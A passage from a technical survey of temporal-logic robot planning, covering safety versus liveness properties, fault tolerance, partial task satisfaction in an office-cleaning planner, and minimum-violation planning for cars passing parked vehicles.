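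Not every liveness property is a renewal property. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it always opens the next file before closing the previous one. Every file eventually gets closed, so the infinite run complies. But after the first step some file is always open, so the only prefix that complies is the empty one, and the rule isn't a renewal property.

Edit automata help even less with a robot's movements. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, and that it can't safely postpone an action whose effect depends on time. Driving has both problems. The robot can't see what is around the corner until it has driven there, and a gap between two pedestrians won't be there a minute later. A monitor could hold back a lift booking until the robot has confirmed an order, but it can't postpone a trip down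 the corridor in the same way.

These results concern monitors that run alongside a program they don't control. A synthesised controller makes all the robot's choices, and in the five-state game it can guarantee GF delivered as long as the doorway is clear infinitely often. The enforcement argument is therefore a good reason to have a simple monitor enforce the safety properties and leave liveness to the planner, but it doesn't show that the safety properties matter more.

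### Waiting as a fallback

In the mail room, the robot can avoid a collision just by waiting, without a plan or any assumption about the doorway. Engineers use such a fallback action when the planner crashes or a sensor fails. The robot then stops making progress, but they assume it still meets every hard requirement. Liveness has no such fallback, because no single action keeps deliveries coming whatever people do. Without the assumption GF clear, even the best strategy can't guarantee deliveries.

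Waiting doesn't satisfy every safety property, however. One of the office robot's rules was that it must go straight from the kitchen to the meeting room, G (kitchen ⇒ X room). If the trace gains an entry every second, a robot that brakes in the kitchen breaks this rule a second later. On the ramp, the robot can't wait at all. Halting a robot also differs from halting a program. Schneider's program takes no more steps after the monitor terminates it. A stationary robot still occupies part of the corridor, and its trace continues as people walk past and deadlines expire. Whether standing there does harm depends on the situation.

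### The precedent in distributed computing

Designers of distributed systems, in which computers cooperate by exchanging messages, have had to choose between safety and liveness since the 1980s. One basic problem is consensus. Each process, a program running on one of the computers, starts with the value 0 or 1, and all processes that decide must choose the same value. Agreement is a safety property, and the requirement to eventually reach a decision is a liveness property.

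Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no protocol can guarantee both safety and liveness if messages can take arbitrarily long and one process may crash without notice. They call a state of the system bivalent if either decision is still possible. Their proof has two steps.

1. Some starting state is bivalent. Suppose instead that the starting values always determined the decision. Changing one process's value at a time, we could get from a start that leads to 0 to a start that leads to 1, so somewhere a single process's value would make the difference. But if that process crashes before doing anything, the others can't tell the two starts apart and must reach the same decision in both.
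2. From any bivalent state, there is an order of events that delivers any chosen message and still leaves the system bivalent. Repeating this step produces an infinite run in which every message arrives and every process keeps working, but nobody ever decides.

No process crashes in the run that the proof constructs. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the other processes can't tell a crashed process from a slow one. Fischer and colleagues stress that their theorem does not rule out practical solutions. It shows that designers need either timing assumptions or a weaker goal, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

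The CAP theorem concerns services that keep data on several servers. Its letters stand for consistency (every answer is correct), availability (every request eventually gets an answer) and partition tolerance (the service copes when groups of servers lose contact). *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) treats the theorem as another conflict between safety and liveness, with consistency as the safety property and availability as the liveness one.

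In the proof, a client writes a new value to one server while the network is down, so the second server doesn't receive it. When another client asks the second server for the value, that server must either risk a wrong answer or not answer. It faces the same choice when the message is only slow, because it can't tell a slow message from a lost one. A service that must always answer may therefore give wrong answers even when the network hasn't failed, just as a robot may push people who would have left on their own.

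Many practical systems are designed to put consistency before availability. One is Chubby, which Google's other systems use for coordination and which runs on the consensus protocol Paxos. According to Gilbert and Lynch, Chubby stays consistent whatever the network does and makes progress whenever the network is reliable. If its servers lose contact with one another, it becomes unavailable. Google usually keeps each group of Chubby servers in a single data centre, where this seldom happens.

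Such protocols rely on the network eventually behaving well for long enough, much as the delivery robot relies on GF clear. Only progress depends on this assumption, so if it is false, the system stalls but doesn't give contradictory answers. A robot designer can do the same by basing the collision rule on things engineers can test, such as braking distance, and using guesses about people's behaviour only to promise deliveries. This argument for ranking safety above liveness depends on how reliable the assumptions are, not on whether a formula has bad prefixes.

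### Systems that keep going

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to cope when something breaks. In *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, Gärtner (1999) distinguishes four forms based on which kind of property survives a fault.

| | Liveness survives | Liveness may fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety survives** | Masking | Fail-safe |
| **Safety may fail** | Nonmasking | No guarantee |

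When the delivery robot's laser scanner fails, the robot masks the fault if a spare takes over at once. It is fail-safe if it brakes and waits for a technician, and nonmasking if it keeps driving and hits a few chair legs while it recalibrates. Masking is the best of the three but needs spare parts or extra time, so designers often have to choose between the other two.

Nonmasking designs have a long history. A self-stabilising system returns to correct behaviour from any state, even one corrupted by a fault, though it may break its rules on the way. Web caches also put liveness first. Akamai's, for example, store copies of web pages around the world, so users sometimes get an old version. Gilbert and Lynch observe that an old version usually does little harm, whereas users have little patience with a slow page.

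The choice between safety and liveness can differ between parts of a system, and even change over time for a single requirement. An online shop can let a shopping cart lose an item now and then but keep its billing records strictly consistent. An airline can sell seats from slightly outdated data while the plane is mostly empty and require more accurate data as it fills. Eric Brewer, who proposed the CAP trade-off, later called the slogan "2 of 3" misleading because it oversimplified such choices.

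Some of a robot's safety properties are good candidates for the same treatment. The office robot of Tumova and colleagues must always stay within wifi range (G wifi). If the only route to one of the desks has a dead spot, a robot that can't break this rule will never deliver there. A robot that may cross the dead spot loses its connection for half a minute and then gets it back. As with web caches, the error is minor and temporary, and refusing to serve does more harm.

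### Deadlines turn goals into safety properties

The main objection to ranking requirements by their logical form is that a requirement's form doesn't show how important it is. "Eventually put out the fire" is a liveness property, and a robot could satisfy it by letting the building burn down, since the fire then goes out. "Put out the fire within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because any run in which the fire is still burning after 60 seconds has a bad prefix. A designer who always ranked safety above liveness would give the fire top priority only in the second version. Adding a ten-minute deadline to parcel delivery would likewise rank it as high as avoiding collisions.

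Deadlines are common because a goal without one is rarely what people want. Signal temporal logic (STL), which describes continuous quantities such as a robot's distance from a wall, lets designers attach a time window to each operator. F[0,60] out means that the fire is out at some moment in the next 60 seconds. The windows can be nested:

G[0,3600] F[0,600] delivered

This formula requires that, from every moment in the next hour, a delivery follow within ten minutes. Nothing that happens after 3600 + 600 = 4200 seconds can affect whether it holds. More generally, if every window in a formula is bounded, there is a time h after which nothing in the trace can change the result. The run up to h is then a bad prefix if the trace violates the formula and a good prefix if the trace satisfies it. The formula is therefore both a safety property and a co-safety property.

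An STL formula with bounded windows is a safety property, and it can't also be a liveness property unless it is trivial. Any run of length h can be continued so that it satisfies a liveness property. What happens after h makes no difference to the bounded formula, so every run would already have to satisfy it. STL also permits unbounded windows, but a planner that computes only the next hour of movement can check only that hour. When the windows are bounded, collisions and late parcels both violate safety properties, so "safety before liveness" doesn't rank one above the other.

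Even without deadlines, the sensible ranking can go the other way. Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, give a robot the task "do not go on the carpets until the slippers are reached":

¬carpet U slippers

The rule that the robot must stay off carpets until it reaches the slippers has the same form as the server-room rule. It splits into a safety property, ¬carpet W slippers, and a liveness property, F slippers. In the paper's example, the robot can't reach the slippers without crossing a carpet. Its owner cares more about the slippers than about the carpet, and sets a penalty of 10 for missing the slippers and 1 for being on a carpet.

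The planner compares each trace the robot can produce with traces that satisfy the formula, and adds up the costs of the differences. If the robot crosses one carpet, its trace is "nothing, carpet, nothing, slippers". The closest satisfying trace is "nothing, nothing, nothing, slippers", so the cost is 1. If the robot stays where it is, it misses the slippers at a cost of 10, so the planner sends it across the carpet. With these costs, the robot would cross carpet up to nine times to reach the slippers, since ten crossings would cost as much as staying put.

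Lahijanian and colleagues contrast this with an earlier planner that never violates its specification. They consider that planner unsuitable when a robot can't make progress without a violation. A planner that always put safety properties first would have the same drawback and leave the robot standing in front of the carpet. But if a toddler is playing where the carpet was, the robot should stay where it is. The map and the form of the formula are the same in both cases, so the ranking of safety and liveness has to come from what the propositions stand for.

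### Choosing the hard requirements

Designers therefore have to decide which requirements are hard, meaning every plan must satisfy them, and which are soft, meaning a plan may satisfy them in part or not at all. The logical form of a requirement helps little with that decision, as the following requirements show.

| Requirement | Form | Can a halting monitor enforce it? | Does waiting satisfy it? | Possible result of failure |
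|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive into an occupied doorway | Safety | Yes, if the brakes work | Yes | Injury |
| Never drive onto the epoxy floor | Safety | Yes, if the brakes work | Yes | A marked floor |
| Deliver within ten minutes of an order | Safety | No | No | A late parcel |
| Put out the fire within 60 seconds | Safety | No | No | Deaths |
| Keep delivering | Liveness | No | Not if the wait lasts forever | No more parcels |

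Permanence is still a good reason to make a requirement hard, provided that the harm is permanent and not just the violation. By this standard, the doorway rule should be hard and the epoxy rule could be soft. The insulin delivery should also be hard, even though "eventually bring the insulin" is a liveness property. Detectability is then a reason to write the requirement with a deadline, so that a monitor can detect the failure and staff can step in.

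The arguments from enforcement and fallback actions apply to requirements that the robot can satisfy by holding back. If all the hard requirements are of this kind and the robot can always stop, a simple monitor can enforce them all, and they can't conflict because waiting satisfies every one. This is the strongest argument for letting the goals give way, but it no longer holds once the designer adds a hard deadline. If somebody stands in the doorway for a full minute while a fire burns on the other side, the robot must either miss the deadline or drive into an occupied doorway.

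## How can a robot do part of a task without breaking a safety rule?

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying five parcels, and two of the recipients have desks on the far side of the epoxy floor, which it must never touch. It could keep off the floor by staying in the mail room, but delivering the other three parcels would be better. To find that plan, a planner needs a measure of how much of the task a trace completes, and a rule for weighing that measure against the safety formula.

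### A preference with two ranks

A lexicographic ordering works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. For a trace σ, let v(σ) be 0 if σ satisfies the safety formula and 1 if it doesn't. Let d(σ) be the distance from completing the task, here the number of parcels that never arrive. The ordering prefers σ to σ′ if and only if

v(σ) < v(σ′), or v(σ) = v(σ′) and d(σ) < d(σ′)

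The robot's three plans, from best to worst, are as follows.

| Plan | v | d |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver three parcels and keep off the epoxy | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in the mail room | 0 | 5 |
| Cross the epoxy and deliver all five | 1 | 0 |

The ordering ranks delivering nothing above touching the floor once. A single score, W·v + d, gives the same ranking if W is greater than 5, because d can't exceed 5. But if people can keep adding orders, d has no upper limit, and whatever W the designer picks, enough waiting parcels will make touching the floor score better than leaving them undelivered. The prices in the slippers example worked the same way.

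Many planners treat the safety formula as a hard constraint instead. They discard every trace with v = 1 and minimise d among the rest. This gives the same result as the lexicographic ordering as long as some trace satisfies the safety formula. Neither approach works well if the robot is switched on while standing on the epoxy, because every trace then has v = 1. A planner with a hard constraint returns no plan. Under the lexicographic ordering, all traces tie on v, so the best one delivers all five parcels, however often it crosses the epoxy.

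Tumova and colleagues distinguish feasibility problems, where the robot's behaviour must satisfy a specification, from optimal-satisfaction problems, where the planner maximises the degree of satisfaction. A planner that ranks safety above the task solves both at once, because it must satisfy the safety formula and then satisfy the task as far as it can.

### Ways to relax a task

Counting parcels works when each parcel is a separate goal. Other tasks have steps that depend on one another or goals that recur, and a planner can relax these tasks in several ways.

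| Change | One-off goal, such as F kitchen | Recurring goal, such as GF recharge |
|---|---|---|
| Delay it | The formula still holds, unless it has a deadline | The formula still holds, but the gaps between visits grow |
| Drop it | The formula fails | The formula fails, even after a thousand visits |
| Reorder it | One visit in the wrong order breaks an ordering rule for good | GF formulas alone don't fix an order, so the robot can change it every round |
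| Skip it as a step | The robot treats the visit as done and starts on later steps | Missing one round does no damage, but missing every round amounts to dropping the goal |
| Substitute something else | A visit to another place counts instead | The substitute can serve in every round or only when the original is unavailable |

Kamale and Vasile (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis with Relaxed Global Temporal Logic Specifications*, list researchers' names for some of these approaches. Substitution falls under "minimum revision", dropping part of the task under "minimum violation", and missing a deadline under "temporal relaxation".

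Counting unfinished steps doesn't work for recurring goals, because the robot never finishes them. A planner can instead measure the gaps between repeats. Tumova and colleagues describe a 2011 method that minimises the largest travel cost between successive visits to a place, such as the robot's base station. A planner can also check which goals recur at all. In *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, Rahmani and O'Kane (2020) plan a finite route followed by a loop that the robot repeats forever, and check which soft requirements the resulting infinite trace satisfies.

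Their example is a robot that juggles and makes balloon animals in a retirement home. Its hard requirement is to visit each of two common rooms infinitely often, which is a liveness property. One possible soft requirement is that the residents of one room never have to watch the balloon act, which is a safety property. So the same kind of algorithm can also put liveness before safety. The algorithm accepts any number of soft formulas, ranked by importance, but the planner described next needs only two ranks.

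### A planner for an office with closed doors

*Iterative Temporal Planning in Uncertain Environments with Partial Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Maly and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner for a robot that knows the floor plan of its building but doesn't know which doors are open. The example is a cleaning robot in an office with a lobby and five rooms. It must water the plants and pick up the supply cabinet key, turn off the coffee machine, and clean the blackboard, in any order. Then it must fetch a duster from the cabinet and dust a desk. It must always avoid a demonstration area in the lobby and never go to the blackboard straight after watering the plants.

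The specification has the form φ_cosafe ∧ φ_safe. With a proposition for each place, the two parts are

φ_cosafe = (¬(desk ∨ cabinet) U plants) ∧ (¬(desk ∨ cabinet) U coffee) ∧ (¬(desk ∨ cabinet) U board) ∧ (¬desk U (cabinet ∧ XF desk))

φ_safe = G ¬demo ∧ G (plants ⇒ XX ¬board)

The formula needs two X operators in a row because the robot crosses the lobby between two rooms, which adds an entry with no true propositions to the trace. The next room after the plants is therefore two entries later.

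The planner translates each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one entry at a time. The task automaton, built from φ_cosafe, reaches an accepting state exactly when the run so far is a good prefix. Its states record which steps the robot has finished. For φ_safe, the planner first builds an automaton that accepts bad prefixes, then swaps its accepting and non-accepting states and minimises the result. The resulting rule automaton has only accepting states and no transition for a forbidden move. For example, when the robot has just left the plants, the automaton has no transition for the blackboard.

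Next, the planner divides the floor plan into triangles that respect the walls and the labelled regions. It combines this map M with the two automata:

P = M × A_cosafe × A_safe

Each state of P is a triple (triangle, task state, rule state). The planner connects two triples if the triangles are next to each other and both automata have a transition for the label of the new triangle. Every path through P therefore satisfies φ_safe, and every path that ends in an accepting task state also satisfies φ_cosafe.

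The distance to acceptance is the smallest number of transitions from the current task state to an accepting one. When the labelled regions don't overlap, it equals the fewest visits the robot still has to make. The cleaning robot starts at distance 5. Turning off the coffee machine lowers the distance to 4, and cleaning the blackboard lowers it to 3. Every visit counts equally, whether the robot is watering the plants or turning off the coffee machine.

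A path through triangles isn't yet a movement that a car-like robot can make, so a lower-level planner tries random steering and acceleration commands and keeps the ones that follow the path. To decide where to search, the upper level gives each state of P the weight

w = (COV + 1) · VOL / (DISTTOACC · (NUMSEL + 1)²)

COV is the number of trial movements that have reached the state, VOL is the area of its triangle, DISTTOACC is the distance to acceptance, and NUMSEL is how often the planner has already searched from there. The planner favours states that have large triangles and are near the end of the task, and it gradually stops searching from states where it keeps failing.

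While driving, the robot checks its range sensor for obstacles that are not on the map. If it finds one, such as a closed door, the following steps take place.

1. The robot brakes to a stop.
2. The planner divides the part of the map around the obstacle into new triangles and updates the affected states of P. It keeps both automata, because the specification hasn't changed.
3. The planner looks for a new path from the robot's current state. The robot doesn't have to return to its starting point, and its finished steps still count.

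If no path to an accepting state remains, the planner has to settle for part of the task.

### Three ways to clean the office

In the example, the doors to the plants and the supply cabinet are closed. The robot can't get the duster, so trying to dust the desk is pointless. Lahijanian and colleagues give two other tasks with the same φ_cosafe. In one, the robot must both dust and organise the desk, and it can organise the desk without a duster. In the other, it must collect rubbish from three rooms, take it to a chute where the supply cabinet was, and then organise the desk. If the robot can't reach the chute, there is no point in collecting the rubbish.

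The formula can't distinguish these tasks because it records only where the robot goes and in what order. The user therefore chooses one of three methods for partial satisfaction.

Under the conservative method, the robot drives to the reachable state with the smallest distance to acceptance. It turns off the coffee machine and cleans the blackboard, which leaves it at distance 3. It could still reach the desk, but it stops because visiting the desk now would break the required order, and the task automaton could then never accept.

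The other two methods can skip a step. The planner advances the task automaton as if the robot had made the visit, but it leaves the robot's position and the rule automaton unchanged. Skipping therefore never lets the robot make a move that φ_safe forbids.

The moderate method first does whatever the conservative method would do, and skips a step only when it cannot make further progress. In the sample run, the robot cleaned the blackboard and noticed on the way to the plants that their door was closed. It turned off the coffee machine, found the cabinet's door closed too, and went to the desk.

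The aggressive method skips steps in the original plan, in order, until the robot can reach the end from where it is. In the sample run, the robot was on its way to the blackboard when it found the door to the cabinet closed. The cabinet was the second-to-last step, so the planner skipped everything before the desk, including the blackboard and the coffee machine, which the robot could have reached.

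| Method | Task it suits | Rooms visited | Reachable rooms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Dust the desk | Coffee machine, blackboard | Desk |
| Moderate | Dust and organise the desk | Blackboard, coffee machine, desk | None |
| Aggressive | Take the rubbish to the chute, then organise the desk | Desk | Coffee machine, blackboard |

All three runs satisfy φ_safe, so they tie on the first rank. Which one is closest to completing the task depends on why the user wanted the steps in that order.

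None of the methods delays a step. The planner adds a closed door to its map as an obstacle and never removes it, even if somebody opens the door later. Lahijanian and colleagues suggest support for disappearing obstacles as future work.

### What the simulations measured

Lahijanian and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated office 10 units long and 5 units wide. The robot was a rectangle of 0.2 by 0.1 units that steered like a car and had three gears. It could use third gear only in the lobby, and it had to stay in first gear in the rooms with the desk and the cabinet. Its sensor detected obstacles up to 1.5 units away.

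The researchers left 0, 2, 4 or 6 obstacles out of the robot's initial map and computed plans 50 times for each combination of map and task. With the complete map, they ran only the conservative method, because the other two methods assume that the whole task looks possible at first.

| Method | Average time per replanning |
|---|---|
| Aggressive | 6.17 s |
| Conservative | 7.87 s |
| Moderate | 10.31 s |

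The moderate method took longest because it had to find a way to every accessible room. Total planning time grew with the number of missing obstacles, since each discovery could force the robot to stop and plan again. With six missing obstacles, the aggressive robot could finish after discovering only two, while the conservative robot had to discover at least four. Building and updating the map took less than a second per run on average, even in the slowest case. Lahijanian and colleagues conclude that the planner works best when only a few obstacles are missing.

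The experiments measured computing time. The claim that the robot never breaks φ_safe depends on how P is constructed and on the assumption that the robot follows the planned path between states. φ_safe doesn't cover unknown obstacles. To avoid them, the robot has to brake in time, and Lahijanian and colleagues assume that the sensor's range is long enough for this.

That assumption doesn't hold at every speed in the simulation. The robot's top speed is 1 and it brakes with a deceleration of 1/6, so its stopping distance is 1² / (2 × 1/6) = 3 units, twice the sensor's range. It can stop within 1.5 units only at speeds below about 0.7. The published algorithm also has no step that checks whether the robot will roll into the demonstration area while it brakes.

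### Skipping a step can break a safety property

The rule "not the desk until the duster" is part of φ_cosafe. Leaving aside the later visit to the desk, it is ¬desk U cabinet, which splits like the server-room rule into the safety property ¬desk W cabinet and the liveness property F cabinet. When the cabinet's door is closed, the robot cannot satisfy F cabinet, but it can still satisfy ¬desk W cabinet by staying away from the desk, as the conservative robot does. The moderate and aggressive robots go to the desk without having been to the cabinet. The run up to that moment is a bad prefix, so by definition they have broken a safety property. The planner's safety guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only the rules that the user put into φ_safe, and the task can contain other safety properties.

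Lahijanian and colleagues accept this as a purely logical violation of the task, which is reasonable for a desk. But suppose a hospital robot must not enter a ward until it has disinfected its wheels. This rule has the same form (¬ward U disinfected). If a closed door blocks the disinfection station, a robot using the moderate method will skip disinfection and drive into the ward with dirty wheels.

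Lahijanian and colleagues prove that under the conservative method, the robot's run is always a prefix of some run that completes the task. The run is therefore never a bad prefix for φ_cosafe, and the robot obeys the safety part of the whole task. For the other two methods, they prove only that the run is a "substring" of one that completes the task. "Subsequence" would be more accurate, because under the moderate method, the robot leaves out steps from the middle.

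A designer can protect one ordering rule while still letting the robot skip other steps by moving the rule's safety part into φ_safe. The hospital robot would get ¬ward W disinfected as a hard requirement and F disinfected as part of its task. The paper's grammar for φ_safe has X and G but no weak until (W), so the designer would have to add it. An automaton that recognises bad prefixes can handle the new rule like the others.

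### What the user has to decide, and what the planner can't promise

Lahijanian and colleagues note that there may be more than one way to split a specification into φ_cosafe and φ_safe. They leave the choice to the user, and the ward example shows how much depends on it.

The conservative method also guarantees only that each new plan is the best one given what the robot has already done and knows at that moment, not that the whole run is the best possible. Suppose that only the door to the coffee machine is closed, and the robot starts with the plants. It plans to visit the coffee machine next and then the blackboard, which φ_safe allows. When it finds the door closed, the blackboard rule stops it from going to the blackboard, because the plants were the last place it visited. It can't go to the cabinet or the desk either without breaking the required order, so it ends at distance 4. If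 it had started with the blackboard and then watered the plants, it would have reached distance 3.

In the paper's example of bad luck, a robot that can't reverse chooses between two narrow corridors, one of which has an obstacle that isn't on its map. If it chooses that corridor, it gets stuck and fails, although it could have finished the whole task by taking the other one.

The result can also depend on how the planner represents the task. Two automata that accept the same runs may have different numbers of transitions, and the planner may then choose different partial solutions. Changing the automaton doesn't affect the guarantee for φ_safe.

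### What later planners changed

Some later planners let the user say which changes are acceptable and what each one costs. Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, send a robot to a supermarket for bread and ice cream. If it can't buy both there, it may get the bread from a bakery for a penalty of 5, get the ice cream from a small shop for a penalty of 7, or leave out the ice cream for a penalty of 12. The planner minimises

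path length + λ × total penalty

With λ = 1, the robot goes to the small shop only if the detour is shorter than 12 − 7 = 5. Unlike the 2016 planner, it can't skip a step that the user hasn't listed.

Kamale and colleagues want the robot to relax the task only when the original is infeasible, so they give the original task no penalty. Minimizing the sum doesn't guarantee this by itself. If the robot needs only bread, and the trip to the supermarket is 10 units longer than the trip to the bakery, the bakery can have the lower sum even when the supermarket is open. To prevent this, λ has to be large enough to outweigh any detour, just as W had to be greater than 5 for the parcels.

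In *Reactive Planning for Teams of Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhang, Kalluraya and colleagues (2024) penalize skipping parts of a task. Each proposition has a penalty for treating it as true when it is false. In their example, four robots are dealing with a fire when a second fire breaks out. The new task forbids the robots to extinguish the second fire until one of them has identified the burning object. Only one robot can identify objects, and it is supposed to photograph the first fire. The planner reassigns the photography to another robot, so the team doesn't have to relax any part of the task.

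If the only robot with the right camera had broken down, the planner could have treated the object as identified and incurred the penalty. A robot might then spray water on an electrical fire. Zhang and colleagues assign penalties to prohibitions too, so their method lets the planner break any requirement if it incurs the penalty.

Other work aims to reduce how often a robot has to give something up. The controller in *Feasibility-aware Hybrid Control for Motion Planning under Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) detects when a robot can't carry out two overlapping tasks together, then decides how to satisfy both. *Sampling-based Task and Kinodynamic Motion Planning under Semantic Uncertainty* (2026) deals with a robot that is unsure what is where, and maximises the probability that it completes its task. The 2016 paper also suggested, similarly, planning with probabilities for where obstacles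 might appear. However, a single probability for the whole specification doesn't rank its parts, so a run that fails because the robot never reached the desk counts the same as one that fails because it drove through the demonstration area.

Wu and Lyu (2026) object to fixed lexicographic priorities in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* because the right trade-off can depend on the situation. In their example, a car in a partly blocked lane must make way for an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep a minimum distance from everything around it. If no movement satisfies all three requirements, a planner that treats them all as hard constraints finds no solution, and the car stops and blocks the road.

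They divide the STL formulas into a non-negotiable set H, which includes the robot's physical limits, and a negotiable set S, which includes both rules and goals. Let ρ be a formula's robustness, its numerical degree of satisfaction, which is negative when the formula is violated. For a distance rule, for example, ρ is the smallest margin in metres. The planner gives each negotiable formula a slack variable δ ≥ 0 and minimises the sum of all the δ subject to

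ρ ≥ 0 for every formula in H

ρ ≥ −δ for every formula in S

If the smallest possible total violation is 0, the car can satisfy everything. Otherwise, several plans may reach the same total by breaking different rules. The planner compares them by the risk to each person or vehicle nearby, which it calculates as the probability of a collision times its severity times the vulnerability of whoever the car would hit. It then presents the plans that no other plan beats on every measure. The user can also allow a slightly larger total violation if that makes a better trade-off possible.

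The method still has two ranks, because the planner may not break a formula in H to satisfy one in S. It differs from the 2016 planner in how it assigns requirements to the ranks. A safety property such as "never cross the double yellow line" can go into S with the goals. Within S, the result depends on the units. If one rule limits distance and another limits speed, the planner adds metres to metres per second, so measuring distance in centimetres would make each metre of shortfall count a hundred times as much.

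## What if the hard rules conflict with one another?

An automatic pump keeps a mine from flooding. It must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when there is methane in the air, because a running pump could cause an explosion. The mine pump is a standard test problem for reactive synthesis, and Georgescu and colleagues write its two rules as

G (highwater ⇒ X pump)

G (methane ⇒ X ¬pump)

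Both formulas are safety properties, since a run that breaks either one does so at a definite step. If the water is high and there is methane at the same moment, the formulas require the pump to be both on and off at the next step, so the controller has to break one of them. Ranking safety above liveness doesn't help it choose between two safety properties, so somebody has to decide whether a flood or an explosion is worse.

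The original specification avoids that decision with an assumption about the mine, G (¬highwater ∨ ¬methane), which means that high water and methane never occur together. Under this assumption a controller can satisfy both rules. If the two do occur together, the behaviour of a shield built from the specification is undefined. (Georgescu and colleagues' own shield responds by repairing the specification while the pump runs.)

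A designer can also write the decision into the rule as an exception:

G ((highwater ∧ ¬methane) ⇒ X pump)

This rule can't conflict with the methane rule, because the two never apply at the same time. The exception has the same effect as ranking the methane rule first. Exceptions work well for two rules, but 200 rules form 19,900 pairs, and a designer would have to check each pair for a conflict. An exception also doesn't specify how a controller should limit the damage when it has to break a rule anyway. Several methods therefore rank the rules and measure the violations.

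### The least bad trace

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives each LTL formula a reward and looks for the trace that earns the largest total reward from the formulas it satisfies. One of its motivating examples is a car that leaves its lane to pass a parked vehicle, since avoiding a collision matters more than staying in the lane. Another is Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may disobey an order if a human life is in danger.

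As with the weights for undelivered parcels, the rewards must be far enough apart to preserve such a ranking. Each must be larger than the sum of all the lower ones, for example 4, 2 and 1.

The rewards are also all or nothing, so a car that crosses the line for three seconds loses the same reward as one that drives on the wrong side all day.

Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems*, measure how much a trajectory violates each rule. They call this quantity the level of unsafety and calculate it in one of two ways:

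- If the car is in a forbidden state, such as being too close to a parked vehicle, the level of unsafety is the time it spends there.
- If the car makes a forbidden transition, such as a lane change, each transition counts as 1.

The second case differs from the measure used in an earlier planner, also from 2013, which was the shortest stretch of time that must be cut from the trace for the rest to obey the rule. Suppose a car drives in the right lane for 10 seconds, changes lanes, and drives in the left lane for 4 seconds. If the rule forbids lane changes, the earlier measure gives 4, the shorter of the two stretches, while the 2020 measure gives 1. A designer who wants as few lane changes as possible needs the 2020 measure.

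The designer sorts the rules into levels of priority, and can give the rules within a level different weights. If λ₀ is the weighted sum of violations at the top level, λ₁ the sum at the next level, and so on, and T is the travel time, a trajectory has the cost

(λ₀, λ₁, …, λₙ, T)

The planner chooses the trajectory whose cost comes first in lexicographic order, so travel time only breaks ties.

### A van on a road with a solid line

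Wongpiromsarn and colleagues take their example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook suggests leaving a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. On a narrow road, a car may be unable to pass without breaking one of these rules.

Suppose a van leaves only 2.2 metres of the lane free and the car is 1.8 metres wide. If the car stays in its lane, it passes the van with at most 0.4 metres to spare. To leave a full metre, it has to cross the line by 0.6 metres. The planner compares three trajectories, with times that are invented but plausible.

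| Trajectory | Collision | Closer than 1 m | Across the line | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 0 s | 3 s | 0 s | 20 s |
| Swing out late | 0 s | 1 s | 3 s | 20.5 s |
| Swing out early | 0 s | 0 s | 4 s | 21 s |

If the ranking is collision, gap, line and then travel time, staying in the lane scores (0, 3, 0, 20), swinging out early scores (0, 0, 4, 21), and the third option scores (0, 1, 3, 20.5), where lower is better. All three tie on collisions, and swinging out early has the lowest gap score, so the car crosses the line. If the line ranks above the gap, the car stays in its lane.

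The designer can also put the gap and the line on the same level. With equal weights, the sums are 3, 4 and 4, and the car stays in its lane. If a second spent too close to the van counts double, the sums become 6, 5 and 4, and the car swings out early. The weights affect only trade-offs between rules on the same level, so they can never make the car accept a collision, because the rule against collisions is on a higher level.

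### How the planner searches, and what it found

A car has infinitely many possible trajectories, so the planner builds a graph from random samples.

1. It picks a random position and heading for the car.
2. It computes paths that the car could drive between this new state and nearby states in the graph.
3. It splits each path at the points where a proposition becomes true or false, and adds up the violations to get the path's cost.
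4. It adds the paths to the graph. One version (RRG) keeps them all, and another (RRT*) keeps a path only if it lowers the cost of reaching a state.
5. It extracts the route to the goal with the lexicographically smallest cost.

Earlier planners also had to track the states of an automaton for the rules, whose number can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues restrict the rules to formulas that the planner can check from two consecutive entries of the trace. Such formulas can express many traffic rules. With this restriction, planning time grows no faster than for an ordinary planner without rules, on the order of n log n for n samples.

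In their simulation, the car has to pass a stationary vehicle on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. Avoiding a collision ranks first and staying on the road second. Keeping clear of the vehicle and staying in the lane share the third level, with equal weights. After 40 rounds of 20 samples, the best costs were as follows.

| Version | Collision | Off the road | Too close or out of lane | Travel time |
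|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRT* | 0 | 0 | 12.7 | 37.0 |
| RRG | 0 | 0 | 11.9 | 35.5 |

The two top levels quickly reached zero in both versions. If all the rules concern states, as these four do, the cost converges to the best possible value with probability 1 as the number of samples grows. The guarantee doesn't cover rules about transitions, and a car in traffic has little time to sample. The plan can also go out of date. At the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars, the entries from MIT and Cornell collided in a situation like that of a parked vehicle moving off while another overtakes it. The 2020 planner therefore updates its graph with the latest observations in every planning cycle.

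The planner considers only trajectories that reach the goal, so reaching the goal is the one requirement it can never violate. This puts liveness before safety. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the whole road. Every trajectory to the goal then passes through the tree, and the planner, taken literally, selects the one that spends the least time in collision. To let the car stop in front of the tree, a designer would have to add stopping to the acceptable outcomes.

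Measuring a violation by how long it lasts also causes a problem. If a car can choose its speed, a faster crash may involve less time in contact, so it could receive a lower penalty. The simulated car always drives at the same speed, so the simulation doesn't reveal this problem.

### Rulebooks

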